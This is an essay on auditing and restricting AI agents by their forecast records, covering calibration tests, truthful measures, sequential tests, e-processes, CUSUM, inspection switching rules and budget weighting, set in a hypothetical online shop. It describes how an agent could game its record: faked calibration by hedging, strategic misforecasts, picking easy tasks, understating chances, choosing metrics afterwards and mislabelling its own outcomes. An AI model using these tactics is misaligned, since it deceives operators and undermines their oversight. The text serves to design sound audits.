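Suppose the online shop's agent has forecast 60% twenty times and 14 of those changes succeeded, two more than the forecasts implied. It has also forecast 70% twenty times, and 13 succeeded, one fewer than implied. For its next change, it forecasts 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. If the change survives, the gap between actual and implied successes for the chosen forecast shrinks if the agent chose 70% and grows if it chose 60%. If the change fails, the reverse happens. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel either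 way, and a finer grid of possible forecasts makes the remainder smaller. The agent does all this without looking at the change. Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name for this than forecasting.

The guarantee no longer holds if outcomes can depend on the number the agent actually drew, as they might when engineers read the forecast first. But Foster and Hart also show that a smoothed form of calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, can be guaranteed without randomization, even when outcomes depend on the forecast.

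Foster and Hart argue that calibration is too easy to achieve to be surprising. They don't suggest that human forecasters consciously follow the recipe, and none of this implies that language-model agents follow it. They propose checking whether a forecaster's new errors tend to offset its old ones. An auditor can run this check on an agent's record, because the errors of an honest forecaster that knows the true chances don't tend to offset earlier ones.

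### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A more sophisticated test doesn't solve the problem if it uses the same information. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a test that compares the average forecast with the overall success rate. An ignorant forecaster can pass by forecasting 100% whenever the sum of its forecasts is below the number of successes, 0% whenever it is above, and 50% when the two are equal. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 changes the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the success rate.

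Suppose a test uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, and it passes a forecaster that states the true probabilities at least, say, 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster that knows the test can then pass it with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, on any sequence of outcomes. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that it also holds for tests with unlimited data, and Shmaya extended the result to a class of tests broad enough to include any practical one. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, as Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration*.

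One safeguard is to require a full theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that rarely rejects a true theory and that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Few human experts could supply such a theory, but an operator could freeze a copy of a software agent and ask it about histories that never happened. The practical value is doubtful, because tests of this kind can take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could factor numbers efficiently. An ignorant forecaster may therefore need a great deal of computation to pass some simple tests, although it doesn't need much to pass a calibration test.

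### Comparing forecasters and rewarding discrimination

These impossibility results concern a single forecaster. Foster and Vohra report that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a test for two forecasters that identifies the informed one within a fixed time. In *On Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) show that two natural requirements leave almost no choice but to compare the forecasters by the probability each gave to the outcomes that occurred.

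In the table of invented forecasters, for instance, one gave 90% to five changes that survived and 30% to five others, of which one survived. Another gave 60% to all ten. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to these results is

(0.9/0.6)⁵ × (0.3/0.6) × (0.7/0.4)⁴ ≈ 36

The outcomes were 36 times as likely under the first set of forecasts, which is strong evidence from only ten changes. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two total logarithmic scores. The comparison doesn't show that the better forecaster is good. Foster and Vohra note that even if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can pass a test designed to find one that does.

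An operator might prefer to compare decisions, with one agent acting and a second recommending what it would have done. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies tests that average a score over many such decisions, when only the actions taken have visible results. A test can identify the better informed agent in the long run if both choose at the same moment, but no test of this type works in general if one responds to the other's choice. The acting agent may also try to win the test instead of choosing well. Because of this, with two options, no test that identifies the better informed agent can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and picking at random already achieves half. It is safer to have both agents forecast the results of the same actions, without seeing each other's answers, and to score the forecasts.

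Audits can also use scores that reward separation, such as the Brier score. The hedging recipe removes miscalibration but produces separation only by accident, so its Brier score stays poor wherever a knowledgeable forecaster could do well. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. It also shows that an operator can correct the calibration as the record grows by replacing each forecast with the success rate among earlier cases with the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original miscalibration, whatever order the outcomes arrive in. Decisions about authority can then depend mostly on separation, which the agent can't achieve just by keeping track of past outcomes.

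The Brier score still has no universal pass mark, so the operator needs a second forecaster or a baseline to compare it with.

### Calibration measures that don't reward false forecasts

Some operators will want a calibration figure anyway, because other people take the forecasts at face value. Common calibration measures can give an agent a better score for misstating chances it knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with events in groups of three. In the shop, each group would be one change with a 50% chance of surviving, then one that is sure to fail, then one that is sure to survive. An honest agent forecasts 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 changes, luck on the uncertain ones gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.3 percentage points.

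A strategic agent also forecasts a 50% chance that the first change will survive. If it survives, the agent forecasts 50% for the change that is sure to fail. If it fails, the agent forecasts 50% for the change that is sure to succeed. Either way, half of the agent's 50% forecasts come true, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest agent's 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues found large incentives of this sort in every established calibration measure they examined. Proper scores don't have the problem, but they aren't calibration measures, since they penalize even a perfectly calibrated forecaster when events are uncertain. The researchers propose calculating the error on a random subset of the forecasts, where each forecast has an even chance of inclusion. The agent can't reliably cancel its past errors because it has no information about which ones count. Under this measure,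 honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies incentives in another measure that random subsets alone don't remove, including one to exaggerate uncertainty.

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the agent submits all its forecasts before any outcome arrives. The measure in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) draws a cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those above and those below it. On each side, it subtracts the number of successes from the sum of the forecasts and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all cut-offs. The shop's agent gave 80% to ten changes, of which six survived. All its forecasts fall on the same side of any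 cut-off, so the result is (8 − 6)²/10² = 0.04. The expected value is the agent's true miscalibration plus a term that no forecast can change, so lying can't lower it. But even this measure doesn't measure discrimination, because an agent that states the exact average chance for every change can tie with an honest one.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, any measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts will sometimes reward a lie. In the paper's simplest example, half the events are coin flips and the rest are certain to succeed. If every coin flip fails, an agent that has been forecasting 50% looks badly calibrated, and it can repair its record by continuing to forecast 50% for the events that are certain to succeed. Such a run is extremely rare, so the gain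 from planning for it can be tiny. The paper makes honest forecasting very nearly the best strategy by subtracting an allowance for luck from an ordinary calibration measure and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

### Flattering records and the audits that expose them

The methods so far take the list of cases and outcomes as given. In practice, influencing that list is often easier than improving the forecasts.

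An agent that can choose its tasks may take mostly easy ones. Suppose edits to product descriptions survive 98% of the time and payment changes 60%, and the agent gives these probabilities as its forecasts. If 95 of its 100 changes are text edits, its expected success rate is 96% and its expected Brier score is 0.03. With an even mix, the same agent would have a success rate of 79% and a Brier score of 0.13. An auditor can reweight the two groups to match the work that wider authority would cover, but five payment changes are too few for a reliable estimate. A better method is for the auditor to assign the agent tasks drawn at random from the backlog.

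An agent can also make its record look good by understating its chances of success. Suppose it forecasts a 60% chance of survival for each of fifty routine changes, and 48 survive. It predicted twenty failures and only two occurred, which looks good to an operator who checks only that failures don't exceed the forecast. Comparison with an outside estimate reveals the problem. If similar changes have survived 95% of the time, a constant forecast of 95% would have had a Brier score of 0.04, against the agent's 0.17. The estimate should come from past changes or a separate forecaster, since relying on the agent's own account of how hard a task is would also make its record look better than it is.

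A vague success test makes it possible to pick the evidence after the action. If "improves the checkout" could refer to any of five measurements, and each has an independent 20% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 67%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the resolution rule and date in its definition of an event forecast. Fixing both before the action prevents this selection. An auditor can check whether the wording is clear by having two people apply the test separately to the same logs and counting how often they disagree.

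Missing outcomes can distort a planner's record out of proportion to their number. If a planner forecasts a 90% chance of survival for each of 100 changes, and 72 survive, 8 fail and 20 have no recorded result, its success rate among the resolved cases is exactly 90% and its Brier score is 0.09. Counting the missing cases as failures lowers the success rate to 72% and worsens the Brier score to 0.23. The true success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and the auditor should use the lower figure when the planner was responsible for the gaps. But a planner that forecast 10% and then abandoned the change would gain from having it counted as a failure, so for the Brier score, each missing case should get the worse of its two possible scores. If a forecast has to be voided, for example because the shop canceled a project, the operator should make that decision and log the reason.

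An agent that judges whether its own forecasts came true can record failures as successes without changing the forecasts. Someone else should judge the outcomes, using logs that the agent can't edit and without seeing the stated probabilities. The definition of failure should also cover conduct. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorized actions and unsafe tool use as failures, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person.

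Finally, an agent's record may include results from earlier versions that no longer reflect how it performs. If version 1 succeeded in 950 of 1,000 changes and version 2 in 30 of 50, the combined success rate is 93%, but the current version's rate is only 60%. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that any change to the prompt, model, tools, policy or workflow, including one the system makes itself, requires retesting whatever it affects. Published results often can't be matched to a configuration this way. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of twelve benchmark papers, some of which didn't describe the software around the model. After an update, the register should keep the old version's failures visible and require separate evidence for the new version.

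### While outcomes are still pending

Outcomes that arrive late can distort a record even when everyone is honest. The shop can record a failure on the day it happens, but it can't record survival until day fourteen. Three days after 100 new changes, five may have failed and none can count as a success yet, so the success rate among resolved cases is zero. If the operator counts everything still running as a success, the rate is 95% and can only fall. The operator can avoid both errors by waiting until every change in a group has failed or reached day fourteen before scoring the group.

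In some fields, outcomes take months to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, examined what an operator can learn in the meantime, using about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. He introduced artificial changes into the data and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect signals detected every change that affected the transactions' visible features, but missed changes that altered only the relation between those features and fraud. No method that uses only the features can detect changes of the second kind, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to produce them.

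For a software agent, indirect signals might include error logs, customer complaints, disagreement with a second model and an unusual mix of tasks. These can justify an early review, but the absence of such warnings isn't evidence of success. The agent's own confidence is an especially poor substitute for missing outcomes. Solozobov describes an open-source method that estimates accuracy from a model's stated probabilities, and notes that it tends to overestimate performance when the relation between features and outcomes has changed, because the model is then no longer calibrated.

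### Rare disasters

Waiting for more results doesn't reliably reveal very rare failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 changes without a failure, that bound is still about 1%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much a failure costs. If each good change earns the shop €100 and losing the customer database would cost €50,000, a 1% rate means an average net loss of about €400 per change. The break-even rate is roughly 0.2%, and it takes about 1,500 clean changes to rule out anything worse. Only changes that could have destroyed the database count towards that total, so even thousands of text edits wouldn't help.

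Forecast scores give little warning of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 0.1% per change. About three out of four agents would get through 300 changes without one. Among those agents, one that forecast 0% would score better than one that correctly forecast 0.1%. Money managers have exploited the same weakness. Foster and Vohra describe how they can use derivatives to look good for long periods while concealing large potential losses.

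An operator can get more evidence by using corrupted inputs, hostile instructions or broken tools to make a copy of the system fail. Pan and colleagues adapt this method from the accelerated testing of physical products. They also insist on recording exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls, because a rate can't be calculated from an incident count alone. These tests show ways the system can fail, but not how often the conditions that cause those failures occur in normal use. More generally, a record earned under observation or at low stakes may not carry over to other conditions.

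### A forecast register and an audit sample

A register builds most of these safeguards into the record. The entry below is invented. The agent and the operator fill in the fields up to and including the resolver's name before the change goes live. After that, nobody can edit those fields, only add to them.

| Field | Specimen entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 2417; 3 March, 09:12, before release | Rules out forecasts made afterward |
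| Planner version | Agent 4.2, prompt 17, tool set C, write access to the catalog | Ties the record to one configuration |
| Source of task | Drawn at random from the backlog by the operator | Prevents selection of easy cases |
| Action | Store product prices in memory for five minutes, with normal monitoring | Defines what the forecast is conditional on |
| Options and forecasts | Five minutes: 85%; one minute: 93%; no change: 99% | Allows a check on the choice as well as the forecast |
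| Success test | No rollback, and no customer charged a price other than the one displayed | Leaves no choice of measure |
| Resolution date | 17 March, 09:12 | Prevents early or late verdicts |
| Outside estimate | 78%, from 60 earlier changes of this type | Exposes forecasts that promise too little |
| Worst plausible loss | €8,000; forecast chance 0.5% | Keeps rare disasters in view |
| Resolver | Payments team, without sight of the forecast | Separates the verdict from the agent |
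| If no result | Failure in the success rate; worse possible Brier score | Removes the gain from missing cases |
| Outcome | Failure: eleven customers overcharged on 12 March | |
| Brier score | 0.72; outside estimate 0.61 | |
| Audit | Selected 2 April; verdict confirmed | |

Auditors can't recheck every entry, so they sample. They should draw the sample after the verdicts are in, using random numbers the agent can't predict, and focus on entries where a wrong verdict would do the most harm. In this example, 400 forecasts came due in one quarter.

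| Group | Entries | Audited | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes, payment system | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded successes, everything else | 300 | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Recorded failures | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No result | 20 | 20 | none to check | counted as failures |

The auditors checked one in five of the 300 ordinary successes, so each wrong verdict they found there counts as five. The register originally listed 340 successes among 380 resolved forecasts, or 89%. The corrected figure is about 329 among 400, or 82%. Sampling error in the group of 300 alone makes anything from 76% to 84% plausible.

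The sample of sixty is large enough to reveal a serious problem but not a slight one. If 15 of the 300 verdicts were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If only one were wrong, the sample would probably not include it. The operator should decide in advance how many wrong verdicts trigger a check of the whole group, since a limit chosen afterward is as easy to manipulate as a vague success test.

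## How many failures justify a restriction

Even with a carefully audited record, an operator can't be sure whether a run of failures reflects a bad planner or bad luck. The operator may therefore restrict a planner that meets the required standard (a false alarm) or leave an unsound one in place (a missed detection). According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, false alarms erode users' trust and reduce an agent's autonomy, while missed detections let harmful actions go ahead. For a given amount of evidence, changing the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

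The acceptable failure rate also depends on costs. Suppose a change to the online shop earns €300 if it succeeds and costs €1,200 if it fails. The shop breaks even at a failure rate of 300/(300 + 1,200), or 20%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns the shop an average of €150 per change, and one that succeeds 70% of the time loses it €150. The operator might reasonably require a 90% success rate and look for a rule that catches an agent with a 70% success rate.

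### Why three strikes is a poor rule

If the operator restricts an agent after three failures in all, an agent with a true success rate of 90% will last 30 changes on average, and one with a rate of 99% will last 300. The rule eventually restricts every agent because it doesn't account for how many successes came between the failures.

Requiring three failures in a row doesn't solve the problem. A 90% agent has about a 60% chance of a run of three failures in 1,000 changes. A 70% agent takes about 51 changes on average to have such a run, and by then it has cost the shop more than €7,000. It is better to count failures within a fixed batch, as bank regulators do with a year of forecasts. But the limit has to suit the size of the batch. A 90% agent has a 7% chance of three or more failures in a batch of ten, so an operator who applies that limit to every batch will soon restrict it.

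### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which weighs each result as it arrives. The evidence starts at 1. After each change, the operator multiplies it by the probability of that result for a 70% agent, divided by its probability for a 90% agent:

failure: 0.3/0.1 = 3

success: 0.7/0.9 = 7/9

The operator restricts the agent if the evidence reaches 20 and clears it if the evidence falls to 1/20. Three failures at the start give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, enough for a restriction. Twelve successes at the start clear the agent. Between those thresholds, cancelling one failure takes between four and five successes, so the number of failures that justifies a restriction depends on when they happen.

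| Total failures | Restrict the agent if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 changes |
| 4 | 9 changes |
| 5 | 14 changes |
| 6 | 20 changes |
| 10 | 41 changes |

Both error rates are at most about 5%. The test takes roughly 20 changes on average for a 70% agent and 25 for a 90% agent. A test with a fixed number of changes would need about 40 for similar error rates. The saving matters when each run is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario with a fixed sample. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five language models, Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%.

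*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) makes explicit that the error rates apply only to agents whose success rate is at or above the higher of the two chosen rates, or at or below the lower. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time falls between them, and the test restricts it a little more than half the time.

A limit of 20 is only a convention, and the operator can derive a better one from the costs. Suppose that nine in ten agents of this type are 90% agents and the rest are 70% agents. Stopping a good agent forgoes €150 per change, and keeping a bad one loses €150. If the operator ignores the value of waiting for more results, the best limit is

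(9/1) × (150/150) = 9

Cheap, reversible restrictions require much less evidence than expensive ones. Under a milder restriction, an engineer might review each change for €30. Reviewing a good agent wastes €30 per change. If review brings a bad agent's changes up to break-even, it saves €120 per change after the fee. The limit drops to 9 × 30/120 = 2.25, so a single failure on the first change would justify review.

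### Evidence that an operator can check at any time

Wald's test uses stopping rules fixed in advance, but in practice operators watch dashboards and act when the numbers look bad. With an ordinary statistical test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove that if each look has at least a chance c of a misleading signal, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one misleading signal in T looks is at least 1 − exp(−cT). With a 1% chance per look, this lower bound is 63% after 100 looks.

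An e-process avoids this. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as a game in which a skeptic bets against a forecaster. Suppose the skeptic starts with €1 and stakes it on the agent's failure, at odds that would be fair if the agent succeeded 90% of the time. A failure triples the stake, and a success reduces it to 7/9. If the agent's failure rate is f, the stake is multiplied on average by

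3f + (7/9)(1 − f)

This equals 1 when f is 10% and is less than 1 when f is below 10%. The skeptic therefore can't expect to make money against an agent that meets the standard, no matter when the betting stops.

A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the skeptic's chance of getting lucky. Let c be the chance that the stake ever reaches €20, and suppose the skeptic stops betting when it does. The average payoff is then at least 20c, but it can't exceed the €1 that the skeptic started with, so c is at most 1/20. An operator who restricts the agent when the stake reaches €20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, even when checking after every change for years. This guarantee applies to each agent separately, so among 100 sound agents the operator should still allow for up to five false alarms on average.

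The skeptic's multipliers are the same as Wald's, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that this bet reproduces Wald's evidence exactly. Other bets are equally safe but may take longer to catch a bad agent. If a failure multiplied the stake by 5 and a success by 5/9, the skeptic would still have no advantage against a 90% agent, but catching a 70% agent would take about 50 changes instead of 22. An operator who doesn't know how bad the agent might be can divide the euro among several bets. With four equal parts, the total is never less than a quarter of what the best bet alone would have produced.

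The limit of 20 is also somewhat cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower limit, for example when the operator commits to stop monitoring after a set number of results.

### Forecasts with different probabilities

The same method can test an agent's forecasts when the stated probability varies from change to change. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the general form of the bet. The skeptic makes a rival forecast for each case. Once the outcome is known, the skeptic multiplies the stake by the rival forecast's probability for that outcome, divided by the original forecast's probability for it.

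Suppose the skeptic suspects that the odds of failure are always three times what the agent's forecasts imply. If the agent states a probability p of success, the multipliers are

success: 1/(p + 3(1 − p))

failure: 3/(p + 3(1 − p))

| Stated chance of success | Multiplier after a success | Multiplier after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 2.14 |
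| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A failure counts for more when the agent was confident. The agent gave ten changes an 80% chance of surviving, and six survived, so the stake would have grown to 2.8. If the agent continued at the same rate, the stake would reach 20 after about thirty changes in total.

This bet detects only forecasts that are too high. An agent that correctly forecasts 60% for every change would pass, although it loses the shop money. The operator can use 50 cents to test the forecasts and 50 cents to test whether the agent meets the required success rate, and restrict the agent when the two stakes total €20. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) describes a broader test that can detect almost any kind of miscalibration in yes-or-no forecasts.

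Tracking the skeptic's stake over time can reveal errors that a single figure can miss. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year. A test on the full year might detect nothing because the two errors offset each other. The stake would rise during a biased period if the bet matched the direction of the bias, so the forecaster would know which period to examine.

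### What can break the guarantee

The standard has to hold for each change given everything that came before, and an average of 90% isn't enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of tasks whose results all depend on a single coin toss. Each task has a 50% chance of success, but half the time they all succeed. When they do, a skeptic who bets on success at even odds, with a stake that grows by half with each success, passes the limit of 20 after eight tasks. If one outage at a payment provider brings down ten of the shop's changes, the operator should count them as one failure, or the stake could grow by a factor of 59,049.

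Late outcomes also require an adjustment. If the agent makes one change a day and each takes fourteen days to resolve, it makes many forecasts before learning how earlier ones turned out. The operator can run fourteen separate stakes, each covering changes fourteen days apart, and average them. The limit for this average rises from 20 to about 143, by a formula in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023).

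Errors in judging outcomes also matter. If a language model decides whether each change succeeded and misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will have a recorded failure rate of 18%. The skeptic's stake then grows by about 18% per change on average, so the operator would probably restrict a sound agent eventually. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of reliable labels to estimate the judge's error rates and allows for them in the test.

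An operator might require a new agent to match the old one's success rate, estimated from a few dozen runs. *Many Steps into One* (2026) proves that treating such an estimate as exact can push the error rate above its stated limit.

### Applications to AI agents

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language-model agents, mostly to decide whether to stop a single task or release a single answer. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to score each step of an agent's work. It learns from past runs with known outcomes how the scores differ between successful and failed runs, and turns each new sequence of scores into a running measure of evidence of failure. It sets the alarm limit using the highest value that each successful run reached, so that only a chosen share of successful runs would trigger it.

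Tests of the method covered six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two agents that used tools and one reasoning model, all since superseded. On one set of questions, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of the failures and stopped 31% of the runs that would have succeeded. The raw scores caught 84% of the failures but stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. On a mathematics set, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the text.

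An operator would probably want a false alarm rate far below 40%. With a limit of 5% and the researchers' method of dividing the error, setting the alarm takes at least 116 successful runs, and learning the evidence measure takes more. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so it would have to be re-established after a major change in the tasks or the agent.

Cho and Sun's system reverses the burden of proof by withholding an answer until there is enough evidence to release it. A small coding model made ten attempts at each programming problem, and the system saw the results of 30 tests but not of another 70. It compared each score with those of 170 wrong programs that had scored well. Because 24 of these had passed all the visible tests, even a perfect score was only moderate evidence, and the system needed several good scores to release an answer.

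With an error limit of 10%, the system released no answers for the 30 problems the model never solved and released answers for 77% of the 148 it did solve. A rule based on the model's confidence released wrong answers for 77% of the unsolved problems. Zero errors in 30 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The guarantee also assumes that wrong answers in use score no better than those in the pool. If each step can at most triple the evidence and the scores depart from this assumption by 2% at every step, the error limit rises from 10% to about 18% over ten steps.

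An operator can let an agent keep its authority until the evidence against it reaches 20, or withhold authority until the evidence for the agent reaches 20. The second rule makes more sense for new agents and for actions that could do serious harm, because it keeps the agent restricted while there is doubt.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the second arrangement for systems made up of several agents. They simulated 8,000 systems, each over 500 tasks, with a success rate of exactly 80%, when a certificate required more than 80%. With a 5% error limit, at most 4.7% wrongly received a certificate under any of the six bets tested. In a separate experiment with 18,000 real tasks, they examined whether two agents fail together. When both used the same model, the first failed 39% of its tasks and the second 37%. They failed together on 36% of the tasks, compared with the 15% expected if their failures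 were independent. A second agent running the same model is therefore a weak safeguard, and its agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence that the first is sound.

In one test of the certification software, the researchers let a simulated system earn its certificate after 14 tasks, then fed in 340 failures in a row. The certificate stayed valid, as the theory predicts, because it certifies only that the evidence once crossed the limit, not that the system is still reliable.

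### When a good planner gets worse

Early success can also delay a restriction. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 changes and 180 of them succeed. The skeptic's stake has then shrunk to less than a ten-billionth of a euro. If every change after that failed, the stake would reach €20 after 24 failures. If the agent's success rate instead fell to 70%, the stake would take about 170 changes to reach €20.

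A method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, fixes this by never carrying forward a stake below 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the rule in this form:

new evidence = (multiplier for the latest result) × (the larger of the old evidence and 1)

Three failures in a row now bring the evidence to at least 27, no matter how good the agent's record was. But a sound agent will also trigger an alarm eventually, because the skeptic gets a new euro whenever the old one has shrunk. The limit controls the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. A limit of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 changes between false alarms, and a limit of 1,000 guarantees 1,000. With the higher limit, the operator would detect a fall from 90% to 70% after a little over 40 changes. The guarantee is conservative, so simulating a 90% agent may show that a lower limit is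 enough.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate a version of the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They limited false alarms to no more than one in 1,000 games on average, and the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. An operator could instead cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often slows detection.

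Operators could shorten the delay by monitoring a signal that is available sooner than outcomes, but such a signal can be unreliable. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to data on agents' activity as they work, and finds that the alarms need recalibrating for each deployment. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), two measures of the quality of language models' replies rose while accuracy fell, so an alarm set to detect a drop in either measure would have missed the problem. The measures rose because the failing models' answers became more alike and still read coherently.

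After an alarm, the old record may no longer describe the agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the operator may need to suspend earlier guarantees and rebuild them with new data. Each new attempt at certification needs a stricter limit, because an unsound agent could otherwise pass by luck on a later try. In *Many Steps into One*, the allowed error shrinks with the square of the attempt number. If the total allowed error is 5%, the first attempt is allowed 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, so the evidence needed to pass is about 33, then 132, then 296.

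### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have long used a graded system in which restrictions can be lifted. The international standard ISO 2859-1 (1999), which grew out of US military sampling tables, sets rules for buyers who inspect samples from a supplier's batches. For batches of 501 to 1,200 items and a quality limit of 1% defective, a typical plan samples 80 items. The table shows the standard's three main levels, with a possible equivalent for the shop.

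| Level | Factory inspection | Equivalent for the shop's agent | Change of level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Accept a batch with at most two defects in the sample | Engineers check a sample of changes | To tightened, after two rejected batches among five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Accept a batch with at most one defect in the sample | Engineers approve every change | To normal, after five accepted batches in a row; to discontinued, when rejections reach five |
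| Discontinued | Accept nothing | The agent makes no changes | To tightened, once the supplier has acted to fix the problem |

These simple counts distinguish good suppliers from bad ones quite well. If 3% of a supplier's items are defective and it is already under tightened inspection, it has about a 99% chance of reaching five rejections before five acceptances in a row. The chance is 12% for a supplier with exactly 1% defective items and about 0.1% for one with 0.5%. A false alarm at the first level subjects a sound supplier to some extra inspection, after which it can return to normal inspection.

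The standard counts only the first inspection of each batch, so a supplier can't improve its record by removing the defects and resubmitting the batch. Similarly, the operator should score the agent's proposals before engineers correct them, so that a restricted agent can't regain its authority through the engineers' work. Another approach is to adjust budgets slightly after every result instead of using fixed levels.

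### When one failure is enough

Some failures justify a restriction the first time they happen. If a sound agent would delete the customer database once in 100,000 changes and an unsound one once in 1,000, a single deletion multiplies the odds that the agent is unsound by 100. The operator also can't risk waiting for a second deletion.

A betting rule can include severity by using losses instead of counting failures. Suppose the shop accepts an average loss of €120 per change, and no single failure can cost more than €12,000. After each change, the skeptic's stake is multiplied by

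1 + 20 × (loss − 120)/12,000

A change without a loss multiplies the stake by 0.8, a €1,200 failure by 2.8 and a €12,000 failure by 20.8. Starting from €1, three €1,200 failures in a row or a single €12,000 failure would push the stake past the limit of €20. But after many successes the stake would be too small for one €12,000 failure to trigger a restriction, so the operator needs either the CUSUM reset or a separate rule for severe failures.

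A restriction rule works best when it names prohibited actions in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, from soft constraints, where the agent may recover within a set number of steps. An agent that exceeds its spending limit or reads private customer data has broken a hard constraint even if no harm follows. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call and external message through a checkpoint that the agent can't alter, where fixed rules can block clearly prohibited actions. The check must come before the action, because withholding the result afterward doesn't undo a deletion. The record should include blocked attempts, because the agent would have broken the rule if the checkpoint had failed.

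A grave outcome is harder to interpret when the agent broke no rule. The agent may have correctly forecast a small risk that the operator accepted, or a supplier's outage may have caused the damage. The operator can suspend the relevant authority immediately and restore it if an investigation clears the agent. People should probably carry out that investigation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work in which automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the responsible step in only 14.2%.

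## How budgets and influence can follow a track record

A restriction rule leaves a planner's authority unchanged until the evidence against the planner crosses a limit. An operator can instead raise or lower the planner's budget a little after every result. Researchers devised the main rules for these adjustments with gamblers, recommendation websites and robots in mind. The evidence for the rules consists of proofs, simulations, tests on past stock prices and election results, and trials with robots, none of which concern language-model agents.

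### Sharing a budget among planners

In 1997 Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published Hedge, a rule that can divide a budget among several planners. It belongs to a family of methods called multiplicative weights. Each planner starts with a weight of 1 and gets a share of the budget in proportion to its weight. After each round, the operator records a loss between 0 and 1 for each planner and updates the weights:

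new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The number η controls how much a loss reduces the weight. *Online Learning* (2018) describes Freund and Schapire's equivalent version, which multiplies the weight by β^loss, with β between 0 and 1.

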